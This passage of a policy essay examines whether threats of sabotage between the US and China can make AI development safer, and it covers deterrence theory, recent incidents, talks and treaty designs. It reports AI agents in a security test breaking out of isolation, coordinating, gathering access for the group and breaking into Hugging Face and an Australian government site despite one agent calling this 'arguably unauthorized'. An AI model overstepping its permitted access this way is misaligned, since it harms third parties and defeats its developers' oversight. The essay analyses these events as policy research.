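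Fearon's point that nobody can rehearse a disarming strike applies to all these attacks. Lalwani asks what a president would do if an AI system reported the location of every Chinese nuclear weapon. To act on the report, the president would have to trust the system completely on the first try, with American cities at stake. AI may also make it harder to be sure where the weapons are. *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* (Lonergan, 2025) describes the view of the researcher Edward Geist, who expects AI to help with deception so much that it becomes a "fog of war machine".

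The best argument that AI could undermine nuclear deterrence is about money. *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) argues that disarming a great power has always been physically possible but too expensive. In its example, a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, so the defender goes broke first. If AI cut the price of an interceptor to $100,000 while the rival's costs stayed the same, the rival would go broke first. A country with a large AI lead could then afford tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit, along with enough radar satellites and underwater drones to follow submarines. Pimpale thinks this could happen by the mid-2030s.

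This is a serious answer to Fearon because it allows for countermeasures and depends on who can pay for them. But the assumed savings look optimistic. In the example, interceptors become a hundred times cheaper, while Pimpale forecasts that AI could make military hardware in general about ten times cheaper, which would only bring the interceptor down to the price of the missile. Even a tenfold saving may be too much to expect. Pimpale uses the accounts of two rocket companies, which spend between 49 and 69 percent of their money on research, development and administration. If AI did all of that for free, costs would fall by a factor of two or three. The rest would have to come from much cheaper manufacturing, which involves factories, materials and technicians. Pimpale does expect larger savings in military work, where paperwork and security clearances add to the cost, and he notes that AI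 would make components cheaper too.

A shield would also have to be nearly perfect. If it stopped 95 percent of the warheads from one fully loaded submarine, ten would still get through. Fearon points out that a desperate country could also smuggle bombs in, much as traffickers smuggle drugs.

Neither side can say much about a true superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues say that people speculating about whether it could disarm a nuclear power are like gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them. Fearon admits he has no countermeasure if AI can brainwash a country's leaders. He also thinks nobody should race to build something that powerful, since no safeguard could make even one's own government trustworthy with it.

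Winter-Levy expects dangerous periods if AI improves faster than a rival can adapt. A rival would notice thousands of new interceptors or sensors spread across an ocean, and would have time to respond. It might not notice that American analysts had started using much better AI to study satellite images they already had.

### How much to fear a rival's lead

If nuclear deterrents survive, a lead in AI is worth much less than the people racing for it suppose. The leader would be richer and better armed, but it could not safely threaten the territory or government of a nuclear-armed rival. Winter-Levy gives the example of Russia, which has an economy about one-fifteenth the size of America's, yet the United States still cannot coerce it on the issues it cares about most. China and the United States could then each accept coming second, and neither would have a good enough reason to bomb a data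 center or skimp on safety.

If Pimpale is right, the country that is behind has to act before its rival's AI is good enough to design the weapons. It could build more missiles, but its rival might be able to counter each one for less than it cost to build. It could sabotage the rival's AI, as under MAIM. Or it could propose a treaty, though Pimpale sees little reason for the leading country to sign one.

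Fearon's argument does not cover countries without nuclear weapons, so they have more to worry about. He expects better targeting and drones to help the first states that adopt them seize territory from weaker neighbors, and he thinks AI could help China disable American forces at the start of an attack on Taiwan.

The evidence so far favors Fearon, at least for the next several years and for any AI that has to act through factories and armies. But a government cannot easily confirm that its submarines are still hidden, so it may prepare for the worst. The easiest precaution is to be ready to launch its missiles as soon as it receives warning of an attack. This would protect the missiles from an unlikely disarming strike, but it would leave the president only a few minutes to decide whether the warning is real.

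## Which AI harms would deterrence leave untouched?

Many of the ways AI could harm people involve nobody whom a threat of sabotage could deter. Nuclear deterrence works on a few people who know what launching a missile would mean and can choose not to. A threat to sabotage AI projects similarly needs people who can see that they are about to cross a line and can stop, and the state making the threat has to know who they are.

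| Harm | Who would have to hold back | Would they know they were crossing a line? | What a threat between states could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| A state bids for domination | Its leaders | Probably | Discourage the bid, if they believe the threat |
| AI escapes from a project to build superintelligence | The leaders who back the project | Probably | Prevent or delay the project |
| AI escapes from an ordinary project | Engineers and managers at a company | Probably not | Very little |
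| People gradually hand decisions to AI | Millions of people in many countries | No | Nothing, or make it happen faster |
| A small group misuses AI | The group's members | Yes | Little, unless a government is helping them |
| False intelligence leads to an attack | Officials who believe it | No | Make them check more carefully, or act more hastily |

The philosophers Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum give a similar list of catastrophic risks in *Against racing to AGI*: AI takeover, world domination, preventive war, a gradual transfer of power to AI, and a series of disruptions that could weaken society until it collapsed. The risks rest on different assumptions, so ruling out one gives little reason to dismiss the rest. They could also arise long after the first AGI is built.

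Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use this list against people who expect alignment research to make a race safe, but it also poses a problem for MAIM. If each of the five had an independent 5 percent chance of happening, the chance of at least one would be about 23 percent. If a standoff eliminated the risk of someone using AI to rule the world but doubled the risk of war, the total would still be about 23 percent. If it also prevented any takeover by misaligned AI, the total would fall to about 19 percent. These figures are invented, but they show how little a partial protection can achieve, even if it works perfectly against the harms it covers.

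### A cyberattack that nobody ordered

In July 2026 AI agents from OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, without being told to. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company was testing how well its models could exploit security flaws, partly to decide what safeguards they needed. It had relaxed the usual safeguards for the test but tried to keep the models off the internet.

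Some of the problems may have had no solution, and OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898. Agents that got stuck found ways to exchange messages, reach the internet and search other organizations' systems for answers. Most of them already had the answer they needed but wrongly believed the grading also checked how they had found it. The break-in did not improve their scores. OpenAI (2026) first described the models as "hyperfocused" on the test, but the later investigation found that some had stopped working on their own tasks and were gathering access and information for the group.

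An OpenAI team had noticed forbidden internet access in late May, but the people who handled a related outage in July did not know how serious it was. The agents were inside Hugging Face's systems by July 11. Hugging Face detected the intrusion and announced it on July 16, without yet knowing which model was responsible (Willison, 2026, *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*). OpenAI's own alarm came on July 19. The company connected it to the intrusion on July 20 and went public on July 21.

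OpenAI never decided to attack Hugging Face, so no foreign threat could have changed its mind. It had decided to run a safety test, which governments generally want AI companies to do. The model that did most of the damage was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release. The test was not an intelligence recursion, so it would not have crossed MAIM's main red line. The agents were no easier to deter. One reasoned that the intrusion was "arguably unauthorized", but the attack continued.

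Threats can prevent some accidents by making people more careful. Companies take precautions partly because the law makes them pay for the damage they cause, and a state could similarly threaten to retaliate for anything a rival's AI did, whether or not anyone intended it. But OpenAI had strong reasons to avoid breaking into another company, and it still took more than seven weeks after the first warning signs to understand what was happening. The threat could also discourage companies from reporting accidents. OpenAI came forward within a day of discovering its responsibility, but a company that expected a foreign government to respond with sabotage might have kept quiet.

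MAIM could make this kind of accident more dangerous. For five days after Hugging Face's announcement, the public knew only that an unidentified AI agent had broken into an important AI company. Covert sabotage would look much the same, so governments that expected their rivals to sabotage AI projects would readily suspect a rival.

### An ally's government servers

In a similar case in June 2026, an OpenAI agent gained access to public and restricted files connected to a statistics website for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. *Australia PM calls OpenAI health website breach ‘obviously unacceptable’* (AFP, 2026) reports that this happened while OpenAI was evaluating its models. *OpenAI Breached Australia's Government Health Portal, PM Albanese Calls It 'Unacceptable'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that OpenAI told the government on September 10, at least ten weeks later.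 The company said that the agent had seen file names and combined statistics but no patient records.

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said he was extremely concerned and that OpenAI had taken too long to reveal the breach (ABC News, *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese*, 2026). His government began checking whether the company's AI had entered other systems. OpenAI apologized and agreed to send its chief strategy officer to a parliamentary committee (SBS News, *OpenAI apologises for AI models that breached Australian government websites*, 2026).

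Deterrence had no part in this case. Australia is an American ally and did not know about the breach for months, and the United States government had not ordered the breach. Australia relied instead on public criticism and parliamentary questions, which work on a company that wants to keep doing business there.

News of the breach broke while Xi Jinping was visiting Washington. In *US v China* (The Straits Times, 2026), Cory Alpert writes that it raised the prospect, for the first time, of AI causing "hostile actions without a political decision behind them". The Hugging Face incident had already shown that this could happen to a company, but an intrusion into a government's servers is more likely to cause an international crisis.

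If the agent had entered a Chinese ministry's servers instead, American officials could truthfully have said that nobody ordered it. They would probably have said the same about a secret operation, so Chinese leaders would have had little reason to believe them. A Chinese threat to punish American cyberattacks would not have prevented the intrusion, but it would have pressured China's leaders to retaliate, because ignoring an apparent attack would have made their next threat less believable.

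### False intelligence about a Chinese ship

In the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, US forces received a false intelligence report that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons program. Lillis and Cohen (2026) revealed the episode for CNN in September, in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*.

Schuler's *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (2026) describes how an analyst at US Special Operations Command asked an AI chatbot about intelligence related to the ship's cargo list, and the chatbot misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the result into a standard intelligence report, which apparently made it look like any other. Military aircraft were already in the air and armed personnel were preparing to board the ship when officials looked more closely at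 the evidence and stopped the operation.

The story comes from four unnamed people, and the Pentagon did not respond to CNN's questions. CNN could not find out what the ship was really carrying. One of the four said the mistake "almost started a war". That is possible, but boarding a cargo ship falls far short of war, and nobody knows how China would have reacted.

In *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, published in The Intercept, Biddle (2026) complains that people worried about rogue AI paid little attention to this case. People chose to use the AI, believed it and passed on its mistake. It had not escaped human control.

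China's nuclear weapons did not stop American forces from preparing to board the ship. The officials involved thought they were stopping the spread of nuclear weapons, and they could not weigh the risk of a mistake they did not know about. Deterrence may still have helped if fear of a clash with China led someone to recheck the evidence, but nobody has reported that it did.

Under MAIM, a state could make a similar mistake about a Chinese data center that seemed to be running an intelligence recursion. The mistake would be harder to correct, because analysts have more experience identifying cargo than judging what a rival's AI is doing. Boarding the ship would at least have revealed what it carried, but a state could sabotage a data center and never learn whether its suspicion was right. The Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* warns that AI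 could give leaders similar false confidence in the information behind nuclear decisions.

### Handing decisions to AI

The ship episode has not slowed the US military's adoption of AI. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a strategy to make it an "AI-first" force, with AI supporting decisions from campaign planning to strikes. CNN found that different parts of the military use different systems and have no common standard for checking AI output, Schuler reports. Officials argue that the United States must not fall behind China or another adversary in using AI, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information*, and Chinese officers could make the same argument about the United States.

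Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect this kind of competition to gradually transfer power to AI. A state can hardly threaten a rival for handing decisions to AI while doing the same. No single step would be alarming enough to justify sabotage, and most steps would involve AI well below the level that MAIM is supposed to forbid. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to compete over drones and robots instead of superintelligence, so people could keep handing military decisions to AI even if deterrence worked as planned.

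MAIM might also speed up the handover of decisions to AI. A government that had only weeks to notice and stop an intelligence recursion would be tempted to let AI sift through the evidence and recommend a response. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that rivals in a standoff would want AI that could police and outmaneuver an enemy, so developers might encourage it to seek power, which could make it more dangerous to its owners. But they concede that states would train AI to serve their own interests anyway, so it is unclear how much danger the standoff would add.

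### Small groups and downloadable models

Governments may not find a terrorist group in time to threaten it, but they can still threaten a state that shelters one. The United States overthrew the Taliban in 2001 for harboring al-Qaeda, and a government that knowingly let a group prepare an AI-assisted attack could expect a similar response. But a few people with a computer and a small laboratory do not need their government's permission, and it may not know they exist.

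This is why Hendrycks and colleagues add nonproliferation to their strategy. The AI policy researcher Helen Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, agrees that the danger is real but thinks restricting access is the wrong main defense, especially for longer than a couple of years. Training the best AI costs more and more, so governments can keep track of the few organizations that can afford it. But a terrorist only needs AI good enough to help make a particular weapon, and the cost of reaching any fixed level of ability falls quickly. Toner writes that a task that requires a world-class computing cluster can often run on a high-end gaming chip a couple of years later.

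She asks readers to imagine that bomb makers needed less uranium every year. Governments could start by guarding enrichment plants, but they would eventually have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because soil contains traces of uranium. Controls on AI would likewise become more intrusive and less effective. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* points out that controlling nuclear weapons took decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation, although enriched uranium is a physical bottleneck.

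Toner would instead use the time between the first appearance of a dangerous ability and its spread, which she calls an "adaptation buffer". Governments could spend it helping power companies improve their security, screening orders for synthetic DNA, or stockpiling protective equipment. They could also lengthen it by delaying the release of some models and by getting better at predicting which abilities will come next.

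For cyberattacks, the buffer is now short. If China's best open-weight models trail by six to seven months, as Barry estimates, power companies would have about half a year to prepare for each new ability. OpenAI expects open models to match the skills in the Hugging Face incident soon. If the six-to-seven-month lag holds, people could download such a model early in 2027, or somewhat later, since the main model in the incident was more capable than any OpenAI had released. Toner admits that adaptation may fail if AI improves very fast or if several new threats arrive together. She also limits her argument to misuse, and is much less confident that people could adapt to AI that escaped their control.

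Once a developer has published a model's weights, sabotage is useless, because copies are already on computers around the world. The Arms Control Association's *Unleashing AI for Peace* warns that when a model runs on a user's own hardware, outsiders cannot detect misuse or enforce safeguards. A threat could work before publication, while an identifiable company can still decide not to release the model. But a company that shares its best AI with everyone is unlikely to be trying to dominate the world, so MAIM gives states no reason to threaten it.

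Keeping such models away from attackers would also keep them away from defenders. Hugging Face used its own open-source models to help contain and investigate the July intrusion. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, concluded that every defender needs broad access to AI, as Axios reported in *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). His company's business depends on sharing models, but those models did help it respond to the intrusion.

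A successful standoff could even narrow defenders' lead over attackers. If threats of sabotage held the leading companies at their current level, open-weight developers could catch up within months. Small groups planning attacks would then have AI as good as the defenders'.

### Slower progress instead of none

Deterrence may only delay even the projects it is meant to stop. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that AI also advances through better algorithms, better chips and new ways of spreading a training run over many sites, none of which depends on a single large data center. Sabotage could hold back the most advanced systems for a while, but developers would eventually be able to surpass those systems without building anything a rival could easily find.

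Suppose a dangerous project needs 100,000 chips today, and better algorithms cut that number by two-thirds every year. The project would need about 11,000 chips after two years and about 400 after five. Better chips would reduce the number further. Attacks on data centers would also slow algorithmic progress, since researchers use a lot of computing power to discover better algorithms, but they would be unlikely to end it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think escalation would become quite plausible if rivals kept threatening each other while dangerous projects became easier to hide.

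Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum still take deterrence seriously, because a delay can be valuable if people use it. Safety researchers would have longer to study each generation of AI before the next one arrived. Legislatures would have more time to pass laws and governments more time to negotiate, which better AI does not speed up much. They think the case for deterrence is strongest if there is good evidence that a catastrophe or a decisive advantage is close and people have few other ways to limit the danger.

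Supporters of faster development object that safety researchers need advanced AI both to study and to use in their work, so a delay would hold them back too. This is partly true of alignment research, but much less true of work on vaccines, protective equipment and laws, which people can do with the AI they already have.

MAIM does not ensure that anyone uses the delay it causes to make AI safer. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI delayed some of its most advanced training and worked on isolating its models, restricting access to them and monitoring their reasoning. It knew what had gone wrong and could try to fix it. A company whose data center had been sabotaged by a rival would learn nothing about whether its AI was safe, and would have good reason to spend the delay protecting itself against further sabotage.

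## What can rivals do to lower the danger without a treaty?

Governments that distrust treaties and do not want to threaten sabotage can still make an AI race less dangerous. They can prepare to survive a rival's lead, reassure rivals about what they would do with a lead of their own, and warn each other about accidents. These steps could make governments less desperate to be the first to build a dangerous system, or to attack a rival that seems about to build one, but they would not stop anyone from building it.

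### Making second place survivable

Leaders will take great risks in a race if they think second place means ruin. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes that the United States prepare to get through the transition to AGI without a strategic disaster, however that transition unfolds, rather than try to win the race or slow it down. This would involve making the American AI industry more resilient to attack and developing ways to counter an adversary's fast-changing AI weapons.

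Frelinger and Mueller draw on developments that stabilized the nuclear rivalry between the superpowers. The obvious parallel is a secure second-strike capability, which let a country tolerate a rival with more missiles.

A worried government could be much less likely to attack if it were able to survive a rival's lead. In the earlier invented example, a state could lose all but 5 percent of what it disputed with a rival. It preferred war to waiting if it put the chance of that loss above 37.5 percent. If good defenses let it keep 25 percent instead, that threshold rises to 75 percent. The threshold for covert sabotage also doubles, from 25 to 50 percent.

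Resilience also weakens the motive to race. In the RAND model by Abraham and colleagues, AGI was worth 100 to the winner and 20 to the loser. A country gained 16 by accelerating alone, before subtracting the 10 it lost by racing in the prisoner's dilemma. If resilience raised the loser's payoff to 60, the gain would fall to 8, which is less than the 10 lost, so neither country would want to accelerate unless the other did.

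These benefits require both countries to feel secure, and Frelinger and Mueller are advising only Washington. American preparations would mainly calm American fears and make an attack on American data centers less rewarding. China's leaders would still fear an American lead unless they thought China could withstand it too, and Washington's chip controls give them little reason to think so. Some preparations could alarm them. A system that protected American cities from AI-enabled weapons would also make it safer for the United States to attack first, which is why American missile defenses worry Russia.

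Resilience can limit the damage from misuse and smaller accidents, and Jackson considers it a competitive advantage. But no country could withstand a superintelligence that had escaped all human control.

### Mazarr's alternative to MAIM

Mazarr, who helped write RAND's 2025 critique of MAIM, thinks its supporters are preparing for the wrong danger. He expects superintelligence to develop through many small steps and to arrive in some fields long before others. Many of its advantages will take years to matter, because people have to validate discoveries and manufacture goods. If he is right, no government will face a single moment when it has to attack or submit. The more likely danger is a growing number of serious but separate threats, such as a new pathogen, an attack on infrastructure or an AI that causes harm on its own. The United States and China could not remove those threats by destroying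 each other's data centers.

Mazarr calls his proposal Resilient Equilibrium. The two countries would formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and the United States would avoid using new AI capabilities in ways that suggest it wants to subjugate others. It would also gather better intelligence on rivals' progress and on signs of accidents or misuse, and keep investing to avoid falling decisively behind. Mazarr emphasizes resilience most. Some measures would protect the AI industry by hiding, dispersing and defending data centers. Others would protect everyone else through better cybersecurity, disaster recovery and practice at running essential services when systems fail.

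Mazarr also thinks MAIM gets the lesson of the Cold War backward. Mutual assured destruction kept the peace because neither side could gain by striking first, whereas MAIM depends on both sides being ready to strike first. He wants anyone who considers attacking an AI industry to expect retaliation.

Parts of this plan work against each other. Hiding data centers makes them safer, but it also weakens the intelligence that Mazarr counts on to keep both sides calm. Investing to keep up with a rival can look the same as racing. A government would have the strongest reason to break its promise not to attack if it thought its rival was about to gain total power, which is also when the promise matters most.

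Mazarr accepts that promises alone cannot overcome the distrust between the two countries, and that leaders might panic if a single decisive threshold appeared. He thinks neither side expects one so far. American officials assume they can stay ahead, and most reports suggest that Chinese experts see a gradual contest in which putting AI to use matters as much as having the best model. Google DeepMind has reported no significant acceleration in its own research, which fits his view, but an intelligence recursion could quickly prove him wrong.

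### Why promises of restraint are hard to believe

A promise not to sabotage a rival does not address the fear that makes sabotage tempting. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) call this the fear of "trampling", in which a state with a decisive advantage uses it to threaten another country's survival. They ask how the United States could convince its rivals that it would not trample them even if it could.

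One difficulty is the commitment problem. A country with a decisive advantage would have little to fear from breaking a promise to its rivals. Voters might not punish a president for deceiving an adversary, and other states might never be able to. Even a sincere president cannot bind the next one, and having so much power might change the intentions of the president who made the promise.

Gestures that require sacrifice do not solve this. Suppose that dominating a rival is worth 100 to an aggressive government and nothing to a restrained one, and that avoiding a preventive war is worth 20 to either. A restrained government would give up as much as 20 to make a gesture that prevented the war. An aggressive one would give up as much as 120, because it can dominate its rival only if it avoids the war. It can therefore copy any gesture a restrained government would make, so the rival can't tell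 from the gesture which kind of government it faces.

A penalty for breaking the promise is better in principle. If trampling a rival carried a penalty greater than 100, even an aggressive government would keep its word. Patell and Guest discuss placing assets in escrow, which the United States would recover if it kept its promise and lose if it didn't. But a sum that looks enormous today might be trivial to a country whose economy AI had made many times larger, and a country that powerful might simply take the assets back.

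The most ambitious option is to make trampling impossible by building AI that cannot or will not help with it. Developers do not yet know how to make AI refuse requests reliably. Rivals would also have to check that every known system had the restriction and that no secret systems lacked it. An AI that designed its successors would have to pass the restriction on to them. Developers might achieve this by making the AI's goals hard to change, but that would also make the AI harder to correct if it turned out to be dangerous.

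Patell and Guest are more hopeful about a less demanding goal, which is to make rivals confident enough of their safety not to attack, even if they are not certain of it. Suppose Chinese leaders see an 80 percent chance that AI can provide a decisive advantage, an 80 percent chance that the United States would gain it, and a 90 percent chance that it would then trample China. Multiplying these gives about 58 percent, well above the 37.5 percent threshold for war in the original version of the invented example. If reassurance cut the last figure to 50 percent, the result would fall to 32 percent, and war would no longer be worthwhile, though covert sabotage still would be.

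Several modest measures together might lower the danger. Regular diplomacy would give rivals fresh evidence of American intentions. Companies could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that define how their AI should behave. Their conduct matters because rivals may not distinguish them from the American government. For example, Chinese military researchers treated AlphaGo, the Go-playing program from Google DeepMind, as a sign of American state power.

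President Trump is sending a different signal. He said in September that "whoever wins AI wins", and Chinese leaders may reasonably wonder what would happen to China if it lost.

### What Washington and Beijing agreed in September

The two governments have made more progress in talking about AI than in reassuring each other. Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in May 2026 to hold official talks on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reported that their negotiators discussed AI in New York in September during trade consultations. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, called this the first AI dialogue between the two countries, but American and Chinese officials had already held one in Geneva in May 2024.

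Xi then paid a state visit to Washington. It ended without a formal AI agreement, as Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit*, point out, but both governments published short descriptions of what they had settled. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two texts. The table adds what each side has reported about human control:

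| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Regular talks | A "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", already established | An "AI Dialogue", which the two sides agreed to establish |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Accidents | A channel for SI incidents | A channel for AI incidents |
| Human control | In November, an agreement that humans must be involved in military decisions | In September and November, a general statement that AI must stay under human control |

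CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the White House said the leaders had also agreed to use the term "super intelligence". The Chinese text did not use it. This difference is mostly harmless, because both terms cover AI in general. The lack of a definition of "incident" in either text matters more. Xinhua's *China, U.S. reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit* (2026) adds that the two militaries agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible.

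*中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* ("What Will China and the US Discuss in Their November AI Dialogue?"), a commentary by 玉渊谭天, an account linked to Chinese state television, suggested that the two governments begin the November talks by defining what counts as a major risk and a serious loss of control. They could then decide which incidents to report, how quickly, what information to share, and what to do if one side failed to report. A week before the leaders met again, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he also expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

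There is little sign that they settled any of this. On November 17, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that public statements still did not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen two days later, the day the new American restrictions on remote access to chips took effect. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reported that Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on AI safety, while Trump opposed global rules.

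On November 20, Bessent announced that Trump and Xi had agreed "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". He called this one of the trip's major achievements (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). China's account in *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xinhua, 2026) includes Xi's general call for human control but no military agreement. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither side has explained how the understanding would work.

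It is unclear whether the exchange due by November took place. On November 24, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) ("What Should the US-China AI Dialogue Discuss Next?") still described it as scheduled for that month. By early December, neither a separate session nor its results had been publicly reported. Officials may have met quietly, or the governments may count the leaders' own conversation as the exchange, since Bessent had said it would advance the dialogue. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

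### What a warning channel could prevent

Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, regards these steps as *confidence-building measures*, voluntary ways for rivals to become more transparent to each other and reduce the risk of accidental escalation. She points out that they include no verification or enforcement, do not restrain either country's AI development, and leave the balance of AI power unchanged. They can therefore do almost nothing to stop one state's bid to dominate the others. They are mainly useful for preventing a war that starts with a misunderstanding.

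The Cold War record is somewhat encouraging. During the Cuban missile crisis, American officials needed about 12 hours to receive and decode a long message in which Nikita Khrushchev proposed a way out. The hotline set up in 1963 carried written messages much faster. Leaders used it during the 1967 Arab-Israeli war, partly to explain what their fleets were doing. In 1971 the American and Soviet governments also promised to notify each other immediately of any unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear detonation and could lead to war. The AI channel has a similar purpose.

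A warning about an accident is more convincing if it arrives before the other government has noticed anything. Suppose an American company's AI agent breaks into a Chinese ministry's servers. Chinese officials discover the intrusion and initially think it is as likely to be deliberate as accidental. Washington then tells them it was an accident. If American officials would say this after 90 percent of accidents and 80 percent of deliberate attacks, the Chinese estimate of the chance that the attack was deliberate should fall only from 50 to 47 percent. A warning sent before China notices the intrusion would be much stronger evidence of an accident, because governments rarely reveal a secret operation that nobody has found. If Washington would send such a warning after 90 percent of accidents but only 5 percent of deliberate attacks, the estimate should fall to about 5 percent.

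Washington would have to know about the accident before it could send such an early warning. OpenAI took days to connect its models to the Hugging Face intrusion, and it told Australia about the breach there at least ten weeks late. A channel between governments therefore needs rules that make companies report quickly to their own government.

Calling a rival during a crisis also helps only if the rival answers. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese surveillance balloon, China's defense minister declined a call from his American counterpart. Kelly and colleagues want the two countries to get into the habit of talking before the first AI crisis, which seems wise given that refusal.

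Rivals could also limit the damage from misuse or an escaped AI by warning each other quickly, though by then the dangerous system would already exist. If one government learned that a terrorist group was using a particular model, or that an AI had copied itself onto foreign servers, it could tell its rival, which could then start looking for the group or the AI.

The understanding on human control would probably prevent fewer mistakes than people might expect. It builds on a 2024 agreement between Xi and President Biden that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons, and it could discourage either military from letting AI launch a major attack. But in the Chinese cargo ship episode, people made every decision and still nearly acted on an AI's mistake. To avoid a repeat, both militaries would need to check the information they get from AI, and having humans make the decisions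 does not by itself ensure that they will.

### Sharing safety research

Rivals can also make each other's technology safer. In 1962 President Kennedy ordered locks for American nuclear weapons in Europe, so that nobody could use one without a code. His administration described the idea publicly, hoping the Soviet Union would adopt it. A lock on a Soviet weapon protected Americans too, because it made an unauthorized launch less likely.

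But when China asked for American help with such locks in the early 1990s, the Clinton administration refused because it feared revealing too much about the design of American weapons.

Sharing AI safety research raises the same concern. A method for checking whether a model deceives its developers might reveal little sensitive information, but a test of whether a model can help make a pathogen may have to describe how to make one. Some safety techniques also make AI more useful. Researchers developed training on human feedback partly to make AI follow people's intentions, and it then helped turn language models into successful products. A government that wants to stay ahead will therefore hesitate to share the most useful techniques.

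The benefits could still be large, because rivals give up less by holding back when safety research is better. In the earlier example from Fudenberg and Koh's model, companies preferred pacing together to racing together only if the risk of disaster exceeded 5 percent a year. If shared research let safety advance 80 percent as fast as AI can, instead of half as fast, that threshold would fall to 2 percent.

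The exchange of testing methods that Bessent described would be a sensible start, since both governments want to know what a model can do before the public gets it. Neither has promised the other that it will hold back a model that fails its tests. In Caixin, Gilad Abiri suggests that the dialogue should next address what developers must do before they release a system.

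## How would agreed international limits work, and could they be enforced?

Nothing in the talks between Washington and Beijing restricts what either country may build. Several groups have designed limits that would, and one has drafted its own as a treaty. The designs differ in how much they forbid and for how long, but any lasting agreement would have to deal with cheating, so the groups also have to answer the doubts that lead some strategists to prefer deterrence.

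### A halt, a slowdown and a one-month pause

The most detailed design comes from MIRI, a research institute that wants to halt the development of superintelligence. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains 15 draft articles for a coalition led by the United States and China. The draft bans any training run that uses more than 10²⁴ floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic calculations that chips perform. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, either of whom can refuse. Smaller runs need no approval.

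These limits are strict. Training DeepSeek's R1 took about four times the computing power the limit allows, and by mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models that exceeded it. Scher and colleagues set the limit low because nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before training it. People could keep using existing models, and the coalition could make exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars.

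The draft would also require every cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, to be in a declared facility under monitoring within 120 days. Sixteen H100s would need about a week to perform 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴, so cheating with a small unmonitored cluster would be very slow. The agreement has no end date. Scher and colleagues would lift the restrictions once researchers had a record of solving alignment problems over several years, which they think could take decades.

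The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, prefers a slowdown. Its *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, describes a scenario called Plan A in which the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. They ban intelligence explosions, in which automated research makes AI improve very quickly, and they cap AI's capabilities. Both countries raise the cap at the same pace until the mid-2030s, when they pause at AI that matches the best human experts. They then put huge numbers of these AI systems to work on alignment inside guarded data centers.

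Under Plan A, companies would have to publish their research, which would help other countries catch up and make cheating easier to spot. In *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* (2026), an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, Kokotajlo says the pause could continue indefinitely if alignment remained unsolved. He and his colleagues give Plan A or something like it a 5 to 20 percent chance of happening. Even if it did happen, he sees a roughly 15 percent chance of total catastrophe, but he thinks every alternative is worse.

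The philosopher William MacAskill asks for much less. In *Idea* (MacAskill, 2026), he proposes that the United States promise to pause its most advanced AI development for one month once AI reaches a threshold defined by technical benchmarks. A panel of experts would confirm that AI had reached it. Governments would spend the month at a convention, deciding how to manage an intelligence explosion. MacAskill wants the pause to come before any country is too powerful for others to bargain with, but late enough that politicians take the danger seriously and can use AI to help them negotiate.

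| | MIRI's draft | Plan A | MacAskill's convention |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it limits | Training runs, AI research and unmonitored chips | Automated AI research and how capable AI may become | The most advanced American AI development |
| Threshold | 10²⁴ FLOP for training, 16 H100s for chips | A ceiling that both countries raise together | Benchmarks, confirmed by experts |
| Who inspects | American and Chinese inspectors and a technical body | Each country's auditors, in the other's data centers | The convention would decide |
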